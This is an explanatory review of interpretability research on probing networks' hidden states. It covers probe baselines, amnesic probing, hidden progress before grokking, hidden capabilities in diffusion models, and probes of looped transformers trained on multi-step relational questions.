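The balanced data also make the practical results look better than they would be in ordinary use. Some of the study's detectors of wrong answers approached 95% accuracy. With errors in 1.04% of sums, a detector with 95% accuracy on both right and wrong answers would raise about five false alarms for every error it caught. In a separate test on word problems, a detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 21 of the 178 wrong ones (11.8%).

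### What the input and the output already reveal

A network computes its hidden states from the prompt, so a probe may be recovering information that was already easy to read in the prompt itself. One check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random parameters. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech 96.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. The probe therefore did almost as well without anything those layers had learned. Training mattered more for the harder task of identifying which other word each word depends on grammatically. The probe's accuracy on this task was 79.9% on the untrained layers and 89.7% on the first trained layer.

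When researchers track a network through training, this control gives the starting point. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses it to separate distinctions that a probe could already make before training from those that became easier to decode during training. The starting point can be high. In one language model, a probe scored 0.928 before pretraining began.

Another check uses a classifier given only the input, like the word-frequency classifier for emotions. The 9-point gap between that classifier and the probe only roughly measures what the hidden states add, since they may have lost some of the information in the words while gaining other information. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. Any improvement by the second probe must come from information that the first could not get from the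 baseline.

Researchers can also give a classifier only the model's visible answer, as Villuri and colleagues did. If a model is usually right, its answer predicts the truth well, so a probe that only detects which answer the model is about to give will appear to detect the truth.

The model's margin, or another measure of confidence computed from its logits, is a stronger baseline. If this measure ranks the items as well as the probe does, the model's only fault may be a misplaced threshold. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence detected false answers better than a probe did in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. The largest difference in AUC was 0.157.

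*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) probed for a model's sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. The probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 in AUC, but it beat a rule fitted to the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. The paper recommends comparing probes with an uncertainty rule by default, because this shows whether reading the hidden states is worth the extra effort.

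### A test with its baselines fixed in advance

With many possible baselines, a researcher could report only those the probe beats. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, guarded against this by fixing the baselines and the rule for success before opening the test data. The model, Gemma 4 31B, read the rules of a small symbolic maze and chose between two first moves, A and B. Sion tested whether the hidden state just before the answer showed where the rejected move would have led.

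The probe had to pick out the state two steps along the unchosen branch from six candidates. Each maze had a partner with a different unchosen branch, and the probe scored only if it was right on both. Independent guesses would achieve this about 2.8% of the time. Sion had already discarded an earlier target because it was the state with the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 pilot mazes, so any program that could find the smallest number could have identified it without looking ahead.

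On 293 pairs of new mazes, the probe scored 2.0%. To succeed, it had to beat all four of these baselines by a margin whose 95% interval lay above zero:

| Baseline | What it tests | Score | Did the probe beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe on the average of the prompt's word vectors | Whether the words alone are enough | 0.0% | Yes |
| Probes trained on permuted targets | Memorisation | 2.0% | No |
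| Seven features of the text plus the model's choice | Shortcuts in the text | 19.5% | No |
| Probes that identify four other states, then a choice between the remaining two | Elimination | About 2.0% | No |

Sion listed three more baselines for description only: one based on the answer and the rewards, one given only the candidates, and a probe for the chosen branch. The hypothesis failed, and the only advantage that remained was over the averaged word vectors. A comparison with guessing alone would also have shown a failure, but not how much could be predicted from simple features of the text.

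Further experiments showed that the failure was weak evidence about the model. The probe compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each candidate's name, and this method could not reliably find even states printed in the prompt next to the chosen action. Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with hidden states taken from where the names appeared in the model's input. In exploratory tests, the score rose to 69%. However, the relevant depth had only two states, one on each branch, and a control that found the chosen state and picked the other scored 82%.

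The last design gave the unchosen branch two possible continuations and swapped which of them led to a reward. In the main comparison, the model's choice and the candidates' vectors stayed identical across each pair, so a decoder using only these could not exceed 50%. This time the probe first had to pass tests on information it should be able to find. It identified a state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, above the 80% that Sion had required, and the chosen branch's continuation 75.6% of the time. It identified the unchosen continuation 52.1% of the time, which is compatible with guessing (p = 0.18). The positive controls make this result more informative than the first failure. Sion still describes the unchosen continuation as undetected rather than absent, since another kind of probe might find it.

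### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe can fail because its form doesn't suit how the network stores the information. The simplest probe in Sun and colleagues' study rounded one weighted sum to the nearest digit and did poorly at every layer. A probe with a separate weighted sum for each digit exceeded 90% accuracy. The digits seem to lie around a circle in the hidden states. No single weighted sum rises steadily all the way around a circle, but each point is the furthest out in its own direction, so ten sums can tell ten digits apart. Both probes are linear, so reporting only that "a linear probe failed" leaves out which kind was used.

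Linear classifiers cannot separate some arrangements of data. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are each +1 or −1, and a conclusion is valid when they are equal. The valid items lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the invalid ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the coordinates is +1 for every valid item and −1 for every invalid one.

The theory of usable information by Xu and colleagues puts a number on this difference. It asks how much a hidden state improves the best forecast that a permitted type of predictor can make. A forecast that gives the true verdict a probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. If F is the set of permitted predictors and V the verdict, then

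usable information = H_F(V) − H_F(V | h)

where the first term is the lowest average cost without the hidden state h and the second is the lowest average cost with it. If the four items are equally common, the best forecast without h is 50%, which costs 1 bit. Linear predictors can do no better with h, so the usable information for them is 0. For predictors that can also multiply the coordinates, the cost can fall to practically zero and the usable information is 1 bit. The hidden state is the same in both cases.

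A more powerful probe is more likely to learn the task itself and needs more data, so the most powerful one available may not be the best. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information. This limit grows with the complexity of the permitted predictors and typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. Even with plenty of data, a powerful probe can miss information that is in another layer or at another position in the prompt.

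### Accessible information that a network does not need

A probe may pass all these controls and still find something irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For some networks, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others trained on the same number of examples with mixed tenses. A probe then had to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on the past tense alone and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses.

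Much of this information came from word vectors that had already been trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two figures dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%. Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The probe did less well on smaller networks, so spare capacity may be one reason why networks keep irrelevant information. The experiments used recurrent networks and networks that simply add up word vectors, not transformers, but they show that a network doesn't always need the information a probe can detect in it.

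Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states, a method they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered last-layer hidden states to BERT's readout and checked whether it still predicted the right words, which it had done about 94% of the time before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

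| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting the directions that encode parts of speech did far more harm than deleting random ones, which is good evidence that BERT uses them. The probe could also detect the ends of phrases, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (about 0.09). The large drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence of use, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states did nearly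 as much damage.

Amnesic probing can delete other properties that correlate with the target, and it removes only information that a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of speech from an early layer, later layers often made them accessible again. The results also depend on the task and the layer. In the table's experiments, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, and the deletion did most harm in layer 6. With hidden words, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could recover them accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe recovers a property best may therefore not be where the network uses it most.

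## Small networks whose internal structure forms before their test scores rise

Researchers rarely know in advance how a language model should represent an answer, so they can't easily tell whether a probe has missed something. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid part of this problem, because researchers choose the rule the network is trained to learn and can sometimes work out the entire calculation it performs after training. They can then check saved checkpoints to find when each part of that calculation appeared.

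### Hidden progress on a problem without partial credit

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s. Each string's label is the product of a few of its entries, for example three out of 50, and the network has to learn which ones. In this problem, known as sparse parity, finding only some of the right entries doesn't improve accuracy. Multiplying two right entries and one wrong one predicts the label correctly half the time, no better than multiplying three wrong ones.

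For most of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly, although a few designs improved from the start. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that training searches at random until it finds the right positions. None of a million runs succeeded very early, whereas a random search is at least as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Runs that began with the same parameters also took similar amounts of time, even when they were trained on different examples.

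A small example shows how training can make progress before the answers improve. Take strings of five entries whose label is the product of the first two. A single unit adds up all five entries, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If training tries to make the output agree with the label, it changes the weight on entry i in proportion to

E[ y · xᵢ · active ]

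where y is the label, xᵢ is the entry, "active" is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all strings. For the first entry, y · x₁ equals x₂, because x₁ times itself is 1. The unit is active when most entries are positive, so its activity correlates clearly with any single entry, and the average is 0.1875. For the third entry, y · x₃ is a product of three different entries. Its correlation with the unit's activity is weaker, and the average is −0.0625. The first update therefore raises the weights on the two relevant entries and slightly lowers the other three. One such unit cannot compute the parity, but its weights already start to single out the right entries.

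Barak and colleagues also proved that such growth can continue for most of training without showing in the network's error. They analysed an idealised network that multiplies several weighted sums together, each containing one relevant entry. In the simplest case, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If there are three and they all start at 1, each weight w grows at the rate w², so w = 1/(1 − t) in suitable units of time. The weight has doubled by t = 0.5 and reaches 10 at t = 0.9. The weights on the irrelevant entries stay the same, and their combined effect is larger than that of the relevant weights until near the end. For long strings, the error is at least 49% for almost all the time the network takes to solve the problem.

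A progress measure is a number that tracks this hidden growth and helps predict when the network will succeed. One of Barak and colleagues' measures is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau and followed a different course when they trained on noise. Weight growth shows only that training is moving towards a network whose hidden states make the answer accessible, not that they already do.

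### A network that memorises first and adds later

In these experiments, the networks usually saw new examples at every update, so they did as badly on the training examples as on any others. When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of examples, the networks memorised them and learned to solve new ones only much later. Power and colleagues had already described this pattern and named it grokking.

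Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a transformer with a single layer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

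The finished network treats the numbers as positions on a circle, in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Adding 113 to a number turns it through k full circles, so the remainder comes out automatically.
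3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between the angle for a + b and the angle for c. This cosine is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) to get the logit for c.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

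Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this calculation. They measured its loss, a penalty that is small when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. The finished network's loss was close to zero. In the activity of the feed-forward part, each frequency has one direction for its cosine and one for its sine. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

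They then applied two new measures to earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the logits that follows the five frequencies. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | Stays high | Falls |
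| 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on test pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle row, training and test loss changed little for 8,000 epochs, but the network gradually changed how it answered the training pairs. At epoch 1,400 it could still answer them without the five frequencies, because it had memorised the answers. By epoch 9,400 its answers depended much more on the trigonometric calculation.

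The correct calculation did not yet produce correct answers on new pairs because the memorised solution was still contributing to the logits. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final jump to weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters throughout training. The trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks never grokked.

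In this failure, the useful signal already reaches the logits, but other signals there drown it out. This differs from both a misplaced threshold and a misaligned readout. Recovering the signal required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use and applying a filter that combined the logits from all 12,769 pairs.

A small fall in the restricted loss is weak evidence on its own, because the filter also averages over the training pairs, so even a network that had only memorised would leave a faint trace of the right pattern. If it had memorised 30% of the pairs, the five frequencies would preserve a little under 3% of the height of its memorised logits. A rise in the excluded loss is stronger evidence, because deleting five frequencies would do little damage to a table of memorised answers.

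Both measures can be calculated only after training, because they rely on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. The researchers say they cannot predict when test performance will jump. They got similar results with other network sizes and other primes, but the gap between training and test performance disappeared when they supplied enough training data.

### Separate speeds for the hidden states and the readout

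A measure built from five known frequencies can't be used for any other task. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that require only the labels. They split each network into an encoder (everything up to the last hidden state) and a readout, and tracked the two separately. Their tasks were modular addition, sparse parity and combining two rearrangements of five objects. They trained a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network three times each on every task.

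Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. When the hidden states of items with two different labels are projected onto a few randomly chosen directions, a flat boundary may or may not still separate the two groups. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions at which it does so half the time. A low value means that the labels are easy to tell apart in many different projections.

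Accuracy along the best direction does not reveal this. Suppose two clouds of points have centres 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, however widely the clouds spread at right angles to that line. Projecting the points onto a direction 45 degrees away gives 97.5% accuracy if the standard deviation at right angles to the line is 0.2, but only 65% if it is 5. An ideal linear probe would score the same on both pairs of clouds, but the critical dimension would be higher for the wide pair.

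In all six combinations of task and network, the critical dimension started to fall before test accuracy rose. The early fall was roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training items and 5–50% on test items. Chou and colleagues use these results to argue against an account by Kumar and colleagues, in which the network's features stay almost fixed while the readout fits the training items, then change when grokking starts. Under a strict version of this account, there should be no early fall.

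The results count against the strict version, but the figures for test items are compatible with a looser one. Where only 5% of the fall came early, nearly all the measured improvement on new items happened during or after the rise in test accuracy. The early period also includes the time when the network was first fitting its training items. Only one of the three runs of the sparse-parity transformer clearly grokked.

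Chou and colleagues also conclude that the readout favours the training items before grokking. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the similarities between hidden states matched the labels, for training items and for test items. Under some simplifying assumptions, this match indicates how quickly a new readout would start to improve on each set. The match was much better for training items than for test items until test accuracy rose, and then the difference shrank. The difference was much smaller in networks set up not to grok.

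But this measure uses only the hidden states and the labels, not the readout's weights. The same result could be described as a bias in the encoder, which groups the training items by label before it can group new ones. A more direct test of the readout is to train a fresh probe on the hidden states of the same training items and compare its accuracy on new items with the network's. Researchers have also done this for language models during pretraining.

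Chou and colleagues used this comparison to re-examine an earlier report of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. That experiment used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and began with unusually large weights. Test accuracy eventually rose to about 80%, although a standard older method can reach nearly 98% on the digits. Before the rise, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the readout was overfitting. But the probe's accuracy was also falling and the critical dimension was rising, so the hidden states were getting worse. On the usual explanation of grokking, they should have been improving during this period.

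Chou and colleagues therefore call this case spurious. When they used 10,000 images and ordinary starting weights, both the delay and the warning signs disappeared. Because they changed both conditions at once, we can't tell which one was responsible. But the case shows that the familiar pattern, in which training accuracy rises early and test accuracy rises late, can accompany opposite changes inside the network.

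They found another mismatch when they trained an image classifier on data with some deliberately wrong labels. Its test accuracy rose, fell and rose again. A probe on its hidden states matched the correct labels more often than the network's own output did, on both training and test images, so the readout was using the encoder's output poorly.

### Measures that give little or no warning

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing progress measures describe solutions with small weights but do not explain why those solutions work on new items. They argue that in modular arithmetic, weight decay spreads the network's representations of the numbers out evenly, but grokking also requires the training pairs to lie close enough to the test pairs. With a badly chosen training set, the network may never reach 100% accuracy on the test pairs, however evenly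 it arranges the numbers.

Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the representations of successive numbers. It changes almost exactly in step with the test loss, so it can track the loss with little compute but gives no advance warning of changes in it.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested how early the older measures can predict a rise in test scores. Their network received two numbers from 0 to 47 and had to decide whether they had the same parity (both even or both odd). The correct answers form a checkerboard when all the pairs are laid out in a grid, so Lin and Wang adapted the restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of the network's output.

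In the four runs examined, the network performed near chance on new pairs for thousands of epochs. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The weights' overall distance from their starting values rose early and then hardly changed. The checkerboard pattern was almost absent from the last hidden layer until the test loss began to fall.

The effect of weight decay on training changed well before test accuracy rose. Lin and Wang went back to saved checkpoints, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. When they did this early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the network later succeeded. From the middle of the plateau onwards, the higher the temporary weight decay, the sooner the network succeeded. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy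 passed 90%. They found a similar change on sparse parity and modular addition.

The ordering shows that the rest of training had become more predictable, not that the network could already detect whether two numbers matched. It is also of little use as an early warning, because Lin and Wang had to train 3,310 altered copies for one run and learned the effect of each change only after the copy had succeeded.

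Their negative result is limited because only 105 of 1,000 runs on this task met their criteria for a long, clean plateau, and because a measure of another part of the network might have detected progress earlier. Still, the same kind of measure that changed for 8,000 epochs before success in Nanda and colleagues' network began to change only about 50 epochs before success in this one. A flat test score is therefore no evidence that the correct calculation is already forming.

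### An image generator and a combination it never saw

In grokking, the test items are new examples of a familiar kind. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a harder test, in which a network must combine properties it has only seen apart. They trained diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The prompt was a short list of numbers giving the colour and size of a circle. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue one. A separate classifier judged the colour and size of the generated circles.

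Park and colleagues first varied how visible each property was. They define the concept signal of a property as the amount by which the picture changes when that property changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z lists the properties, zᵢ is one of them, and G turns the list into a picture. Colour has a stronger signal when the circles are bright red and bright blue than when they are two similar shades of purple. Size has a stronger signal when the circles differ more in size. The stronger a property's signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to get that property right in the unseen combination.

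The signals also determined which mistake the model made first. When asked for a small blue circle, the model at first produced something close to a small red one if size had the stronger signal, or something closer to a large blue one if colour did. Park and colleagues call this "concept memorisation", because the model produces a combination from its training data. When they plotted the model's progress with colour on one axis and size on the other, the path headed towards the wrong combination and then turned sharply towards the right one.

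They suspected that the model became able to combine the two properties at this turn, even though its pictures were still wrong. To test this, they took checkpoints from five runs and asked for small blue circles in three ways:

- **Ordinary prompt.** They gave the usual numbers for "small" and "blue".
- **Edited conditioning vector.** The model converts the prompt into a longer internal list of numbers, h. They added a multiple of its "blue" component and subtracted a multiple of its "large" component, h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large, and tried 16 combinations of α and β.
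- **Exaggerated prompt.** They asked for a stronger blue than the training pictures contained. If the usual blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). They tried five shades and reported the best result.

In all five runs, the models drew small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps when given the edited vector and the exaggerated prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the models succeeded from about 8,000 steps in some runs and did not succeed during the experiment in others. Anyone who tested only with ordinary prompts would have found the ability about 2,000 steps late in some runs and missed it in others.

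The gap also appeared when the training prompts were less informative. Park and colleagues trained models on circles and triangles, hid the word "red" in half of the prompts for red triangles, and then asked the models for blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts worked every time after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

### The embedding swap and the photographs of faces

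Park and colleagues suspected that the embedding module, the small part of the model that converts the prompt into h, was still inadequate between 6,000 and 8,000 steps. They took this module from the end of training and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, the earlier model then drew small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting at about the same point in training as the edited vectors had begun to work. In these runs, the rest of the network was apparently ready before the embedding module could convert the prompt into a usable h. In other runs the swap did not work, so this explanation does not cover every case.

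They also trained the same type of model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. In one experiment, the training pictures included men with and without hats, but women only without hats. After 2 million training steps, ordinary requests for a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without one. Edited vectors could produce the missing combination, and their success rate rose at around 500,000 steps.

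In another experiment the missing combination was a smiling woman. The model first drew women who were not smiling, and its path on the chart then turned, much as it had with the circles. But it never fully mastered the combination in 2 million steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that edits can reveal more than ordinary prompts, but unlike some of the runs with circles, it doesn't show the model eventually succeeding after a delay.

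### Gradual growth and sudden change

Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking. In the studies by Barak, Nanda and their colleagues, the internal structure grew gradually while the test score stayed flat. In the image generators that Park and colleagues studied, the ability to combine properties seemed to arrive suddenly even inside the model, and ordinary prompts could elicit it only later.

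| Study | First sign of internal change | Ordinary test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | Restricted and excluded losses start to change at about epoch 1,400 | Improves from about epoch 9,400 |
| Lin and Wang, matching even and odd | Restricted loss falls about 50 epochs before the test loss | Improves after a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs |
| Park and colleagues, small blue circles | Edited and exaggerated inputs work from about step 6,000 | Works from about step 8,000 in some runs |

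The contrast may partly come from the measures used. A loss can record slight improvements, whereas Park and colleagues' test of the edited inputs counts how often a picture passes as small and blue, and that count can jump even if the picture changes smoothly. The sharp turn on the chart also does not prove an abrupt internal change, because the chart shows the pictures that the model produces, not its hidden states, and has no time axis. Park and colleagues reproduced the turns with a simple equation in which the model's target moves smoothly, along an S-shaped curve, from the wrong combination to the right one.

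Suppose the blueness of a small circle in the picture equals g times the blueness of the prompt, and the classifier accepts anything above 0.5. Then g must exceed 0.83 for an ordinary prompt of 0.6, but only 0.53 for an exaggerated prompt of 0.95. If g grew steadily throughout training, the exaggerated prompt would start to work well before the ordinary one, even though nothing special happened inside the model at either point.

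Some of the evidence does not fit this simple picture well. The edited and exaggerated inputs began to work at about the same time in every run, while success with the ordinary prompt varied widely. Park and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, another common way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, and it helped only after the turn. Reporting results for the five exaggerated shades separately would be a useful further test. Stronger shades should start to work earlier than weaker ones if the response to colour grew steadily, but all five should start at about the same time if the model acquired a new ability at about step 6,000.

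### Whether the edit elicits the ability or supplies part of it

If an edited input produces the right picture, the researcher may have revealed an ability the model already had, or may have supplied part of the answer. The edits in this experiment contain the answer in one sense, since they push the model towards "blue" and away from "large". But the ordinary prompt also specifies a small blue circle, so the edits mostly strengthened the instruction rather than adding information about which picture to draw. The same edits failed at earlier checkpoints, so they could not produce the picture on their own.

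The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Park and colleagues built the "blue" component for the edited vector by feeding the model the most exaggerated blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Both methods therefore rely on the model's response to an extreme colour, so one would expect them to start working at similar times. Park and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of strengths for the edited vector and five shades for the exaggerated prompt, which gave each method several chances to succeed. A stricter test would choose one strength on some runs and apply it unchanged to others.

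The embedding swap adds more to the model than the other edits do, because the new module has been trained for thousands of further steps. Its success shows that the rest of the model at step 6,000 could already draw a small blue circle when given suitable embeddings, but not that the original model could produce those embeddings.

For the circles, the evidence suggests that by about step 6,000 the models could draw the new combination if given a stronger signal than their training had provided. Whether this counts as having the ability depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to predict what ordinary users will get, the models gained the ability at step 8,000 or never, but if it is meant to find out what a determined user could get, they had it by about step 6,000. A better edit than those Park and colleagues tried might have worked even earlier.

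## A network trained on multi-step relations and probed before it could answer

Park and colleagues judged their image generators by the pictures they produced, not by their hidden states. In August 2026, Lam-Muir recorded when small networks first answered questions like Ann's correctly, and also probed their internal representations on questions they could not yet answer.

### A closed world of 2,000 facts

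The design comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026). Their artificial world has 200 entities and 10 relations. Each relation links every entity to exactly one other, which makes 2,000 facts. A question gives a starting entity and k relations, such as "Ann, mother, employer" for k = 2, and the network must name the last entity in the chain. The training examples for such questions never show the entities in between.

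No two entities are linked to the same entity by the same relation. If "mother" were one of the relations, for example, no two entities could have the same mother. Kohli and colleagues added this rule because of a problem with an earlier version of the world, in which networks trained on questions of up to 40 steps seemed to answer questions of 80 steps. Activation patching on a 60-step question showed that the network's answer depended mostly on the last few relations, which were nearly enough to determine the correct answer. Under the new rule, any entity could still be the answer if only the last few relations are known.

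The network has about 30 million parameters and a single block of four layers, which it runs several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Because every pass uses the same layers, the network can look up any fact in any pass, which eases the timing problem that Biran and colleagues found.

Training follows a curriculum. The network starts with single facts and two-step questions, and three-step questions are added to the training set only when it answers more than 95% of held-out two-step questions correctly. The same rule applies to each later stage, so a network in the three-step stage has never trained on a four-step question.

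Lam-Muir trained separate networks on two wordings of these questions, one in symbols and one in English-like sentences. The wordings differed in vocabulary, grammar, length and the order of the relations, but the world, architecture, curriculum and 95% criterion were the same.

### Thirteen thousand epochs, then eight

| Stage | Wording | Epochs needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Symbols | 70 |
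| Three steps | Sentences | 13,055 |
| Four steps | Sentences | 8 |
| Five steps | Sentences | Not passed after at least 6,400 (best score 91.3%) |

The three-step stage took about 186 times as long in sentences as in symbols. The wordings differed in four ways at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. The order of the relations is a plausible cause. In "Ann, mother, employer", the network can look up Ann's mother, Ruth, when it processes "mother". In a phrase like "the employer of the mother of Ann", it can't look up anyone until the last word, because each position in this kind of transformer receives information only from earlier ones. The sentences were also longer, which might have slowed learning too.

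The ratio is large, but its exact value is less reliable. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) retrained one of Kohli and colleagues' networks from three random starting points. The runs took 788, 1,400 and 2,051 epochs to finish the same curriculum up to 13 steps. The starting point can therefore change the number of epochs needed by a factor of two or three, but it is very unlikely to account for a factor of 186.

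The measured difference between the wordings also depends on the stage at which they are compared. In a companion paper, *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), Lam-Muir reports that a symbolic network spent about 2,808 epochs learning its first composition and then needed much less training to extend it to longer chains. Kohli and colleagues saw the same pattern. One of their networks needed over 1.3 million updates to learn questions of up to four steps, and very few more to reach 19 steps. If the symbolic network had already done most of its training at two steps, comparing the wordings at three steps exaggerates the overall difference between them.

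Lam-Muir's behavioural record does not support the conclusion that the sentence network acquired a general ability to follow chains during the long stage of 13,055 epochs, and that the four-step questions in the next 8 epochs merely brought it out. Throughout the long stage, the network never got more than 3 of 40 held-out four-step questions right, and at the end it got none. Random guessing among 40 possible answers would get three or more right in about 8% of such tests, so a best score of 3 over many checkpoints could easily occur by chance.

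Eight epochs also give the network plenty of opportunity to learn something new. With the quantities of data in Kohli and colleagues' recipe, an epoch of the four-step stage contains 47,000 examples, 15,000 of them four-step questions. Eight epochs would then come to about 2,900 updates, and the network would be trained on each four-step question and its answer eight times.

The fast learning does show that the long stage prepared the network well to learn four-step questions. The network might have had a nearly complete routine that needed a small correction, or only some useful parts from which training could quickly build one. One way to look for an existing routine would be to run the network for extra passes. Kohli and colleagues found that extra passes let some of their networks answer longer questions than any in their training, but not the networks that had learned only two-step questions.

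The five-step stage gives further reason to doubt that the network had learned a fully general routine for following chains, since such a routine should have made this stage easy too. However, this evidence depends heavily on the behavioural criterion. The network did not reach 95% accuracy in 6,400 epochs, but its best score was 91.3%, which would have met a criterion of 90%.

### Probes on questions the network could not yet answer

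A network's hidden states may already contain information about the answers even when its scores are low. To test this, Lam-Muir took questions that a network later answered correctly and recorded its hidden states at checkpoints from before it could answer them. Lam-Muir then tested whether a linear probe could use those states to pick the right answer from 40 candidates. Lam-Muir fixed the procedure before seeing the results.

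| | Sentences | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the partly trained network | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Even guessing among 40 answers | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| p-value | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Answers that contributed to the result | 16 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Each p-value appears to come from 1,000 random shuffles. The unrounded p-value for sentences, 0.012987, is 13/1,001, which is the result if 12 shuffles do at least as well as the real data. The p-value for symbols, 0.000999, is 1/1,001, which means none did.

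For sentences, some answers were more common than others among the tested questions, and a baseline that used only these frequencies scored 4.8%, better than guessing. On 1,000 independent questions, the probe would get about 56 right and the frequency baseline about 48. The standard error of the probe's score would be about 7 questions, almost the whole difference.

Lam-Muir can reply that the probe on the untrained network could have learned the same frequencies from its labels, yet it scored only 2.5%, so the frequencies don't automatically raise a probe's score. This is a fair point, but one probe may still have happened to favour the common answers more than the other did, so the sentence result is best treated as a hint.

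The result for symbols is stronger, since 10.2% is more than twice the score on the untrained network. But the probe was still wrong about nine times out of ten, and a hidden state could produce such a score without containing the answer. If it only showed which ten of the 40 candidates were still possible, guessing among those ten would be right 10% of the time. The probe therefore found some information about the answer before the network could answer, but no sign of a complete answer.

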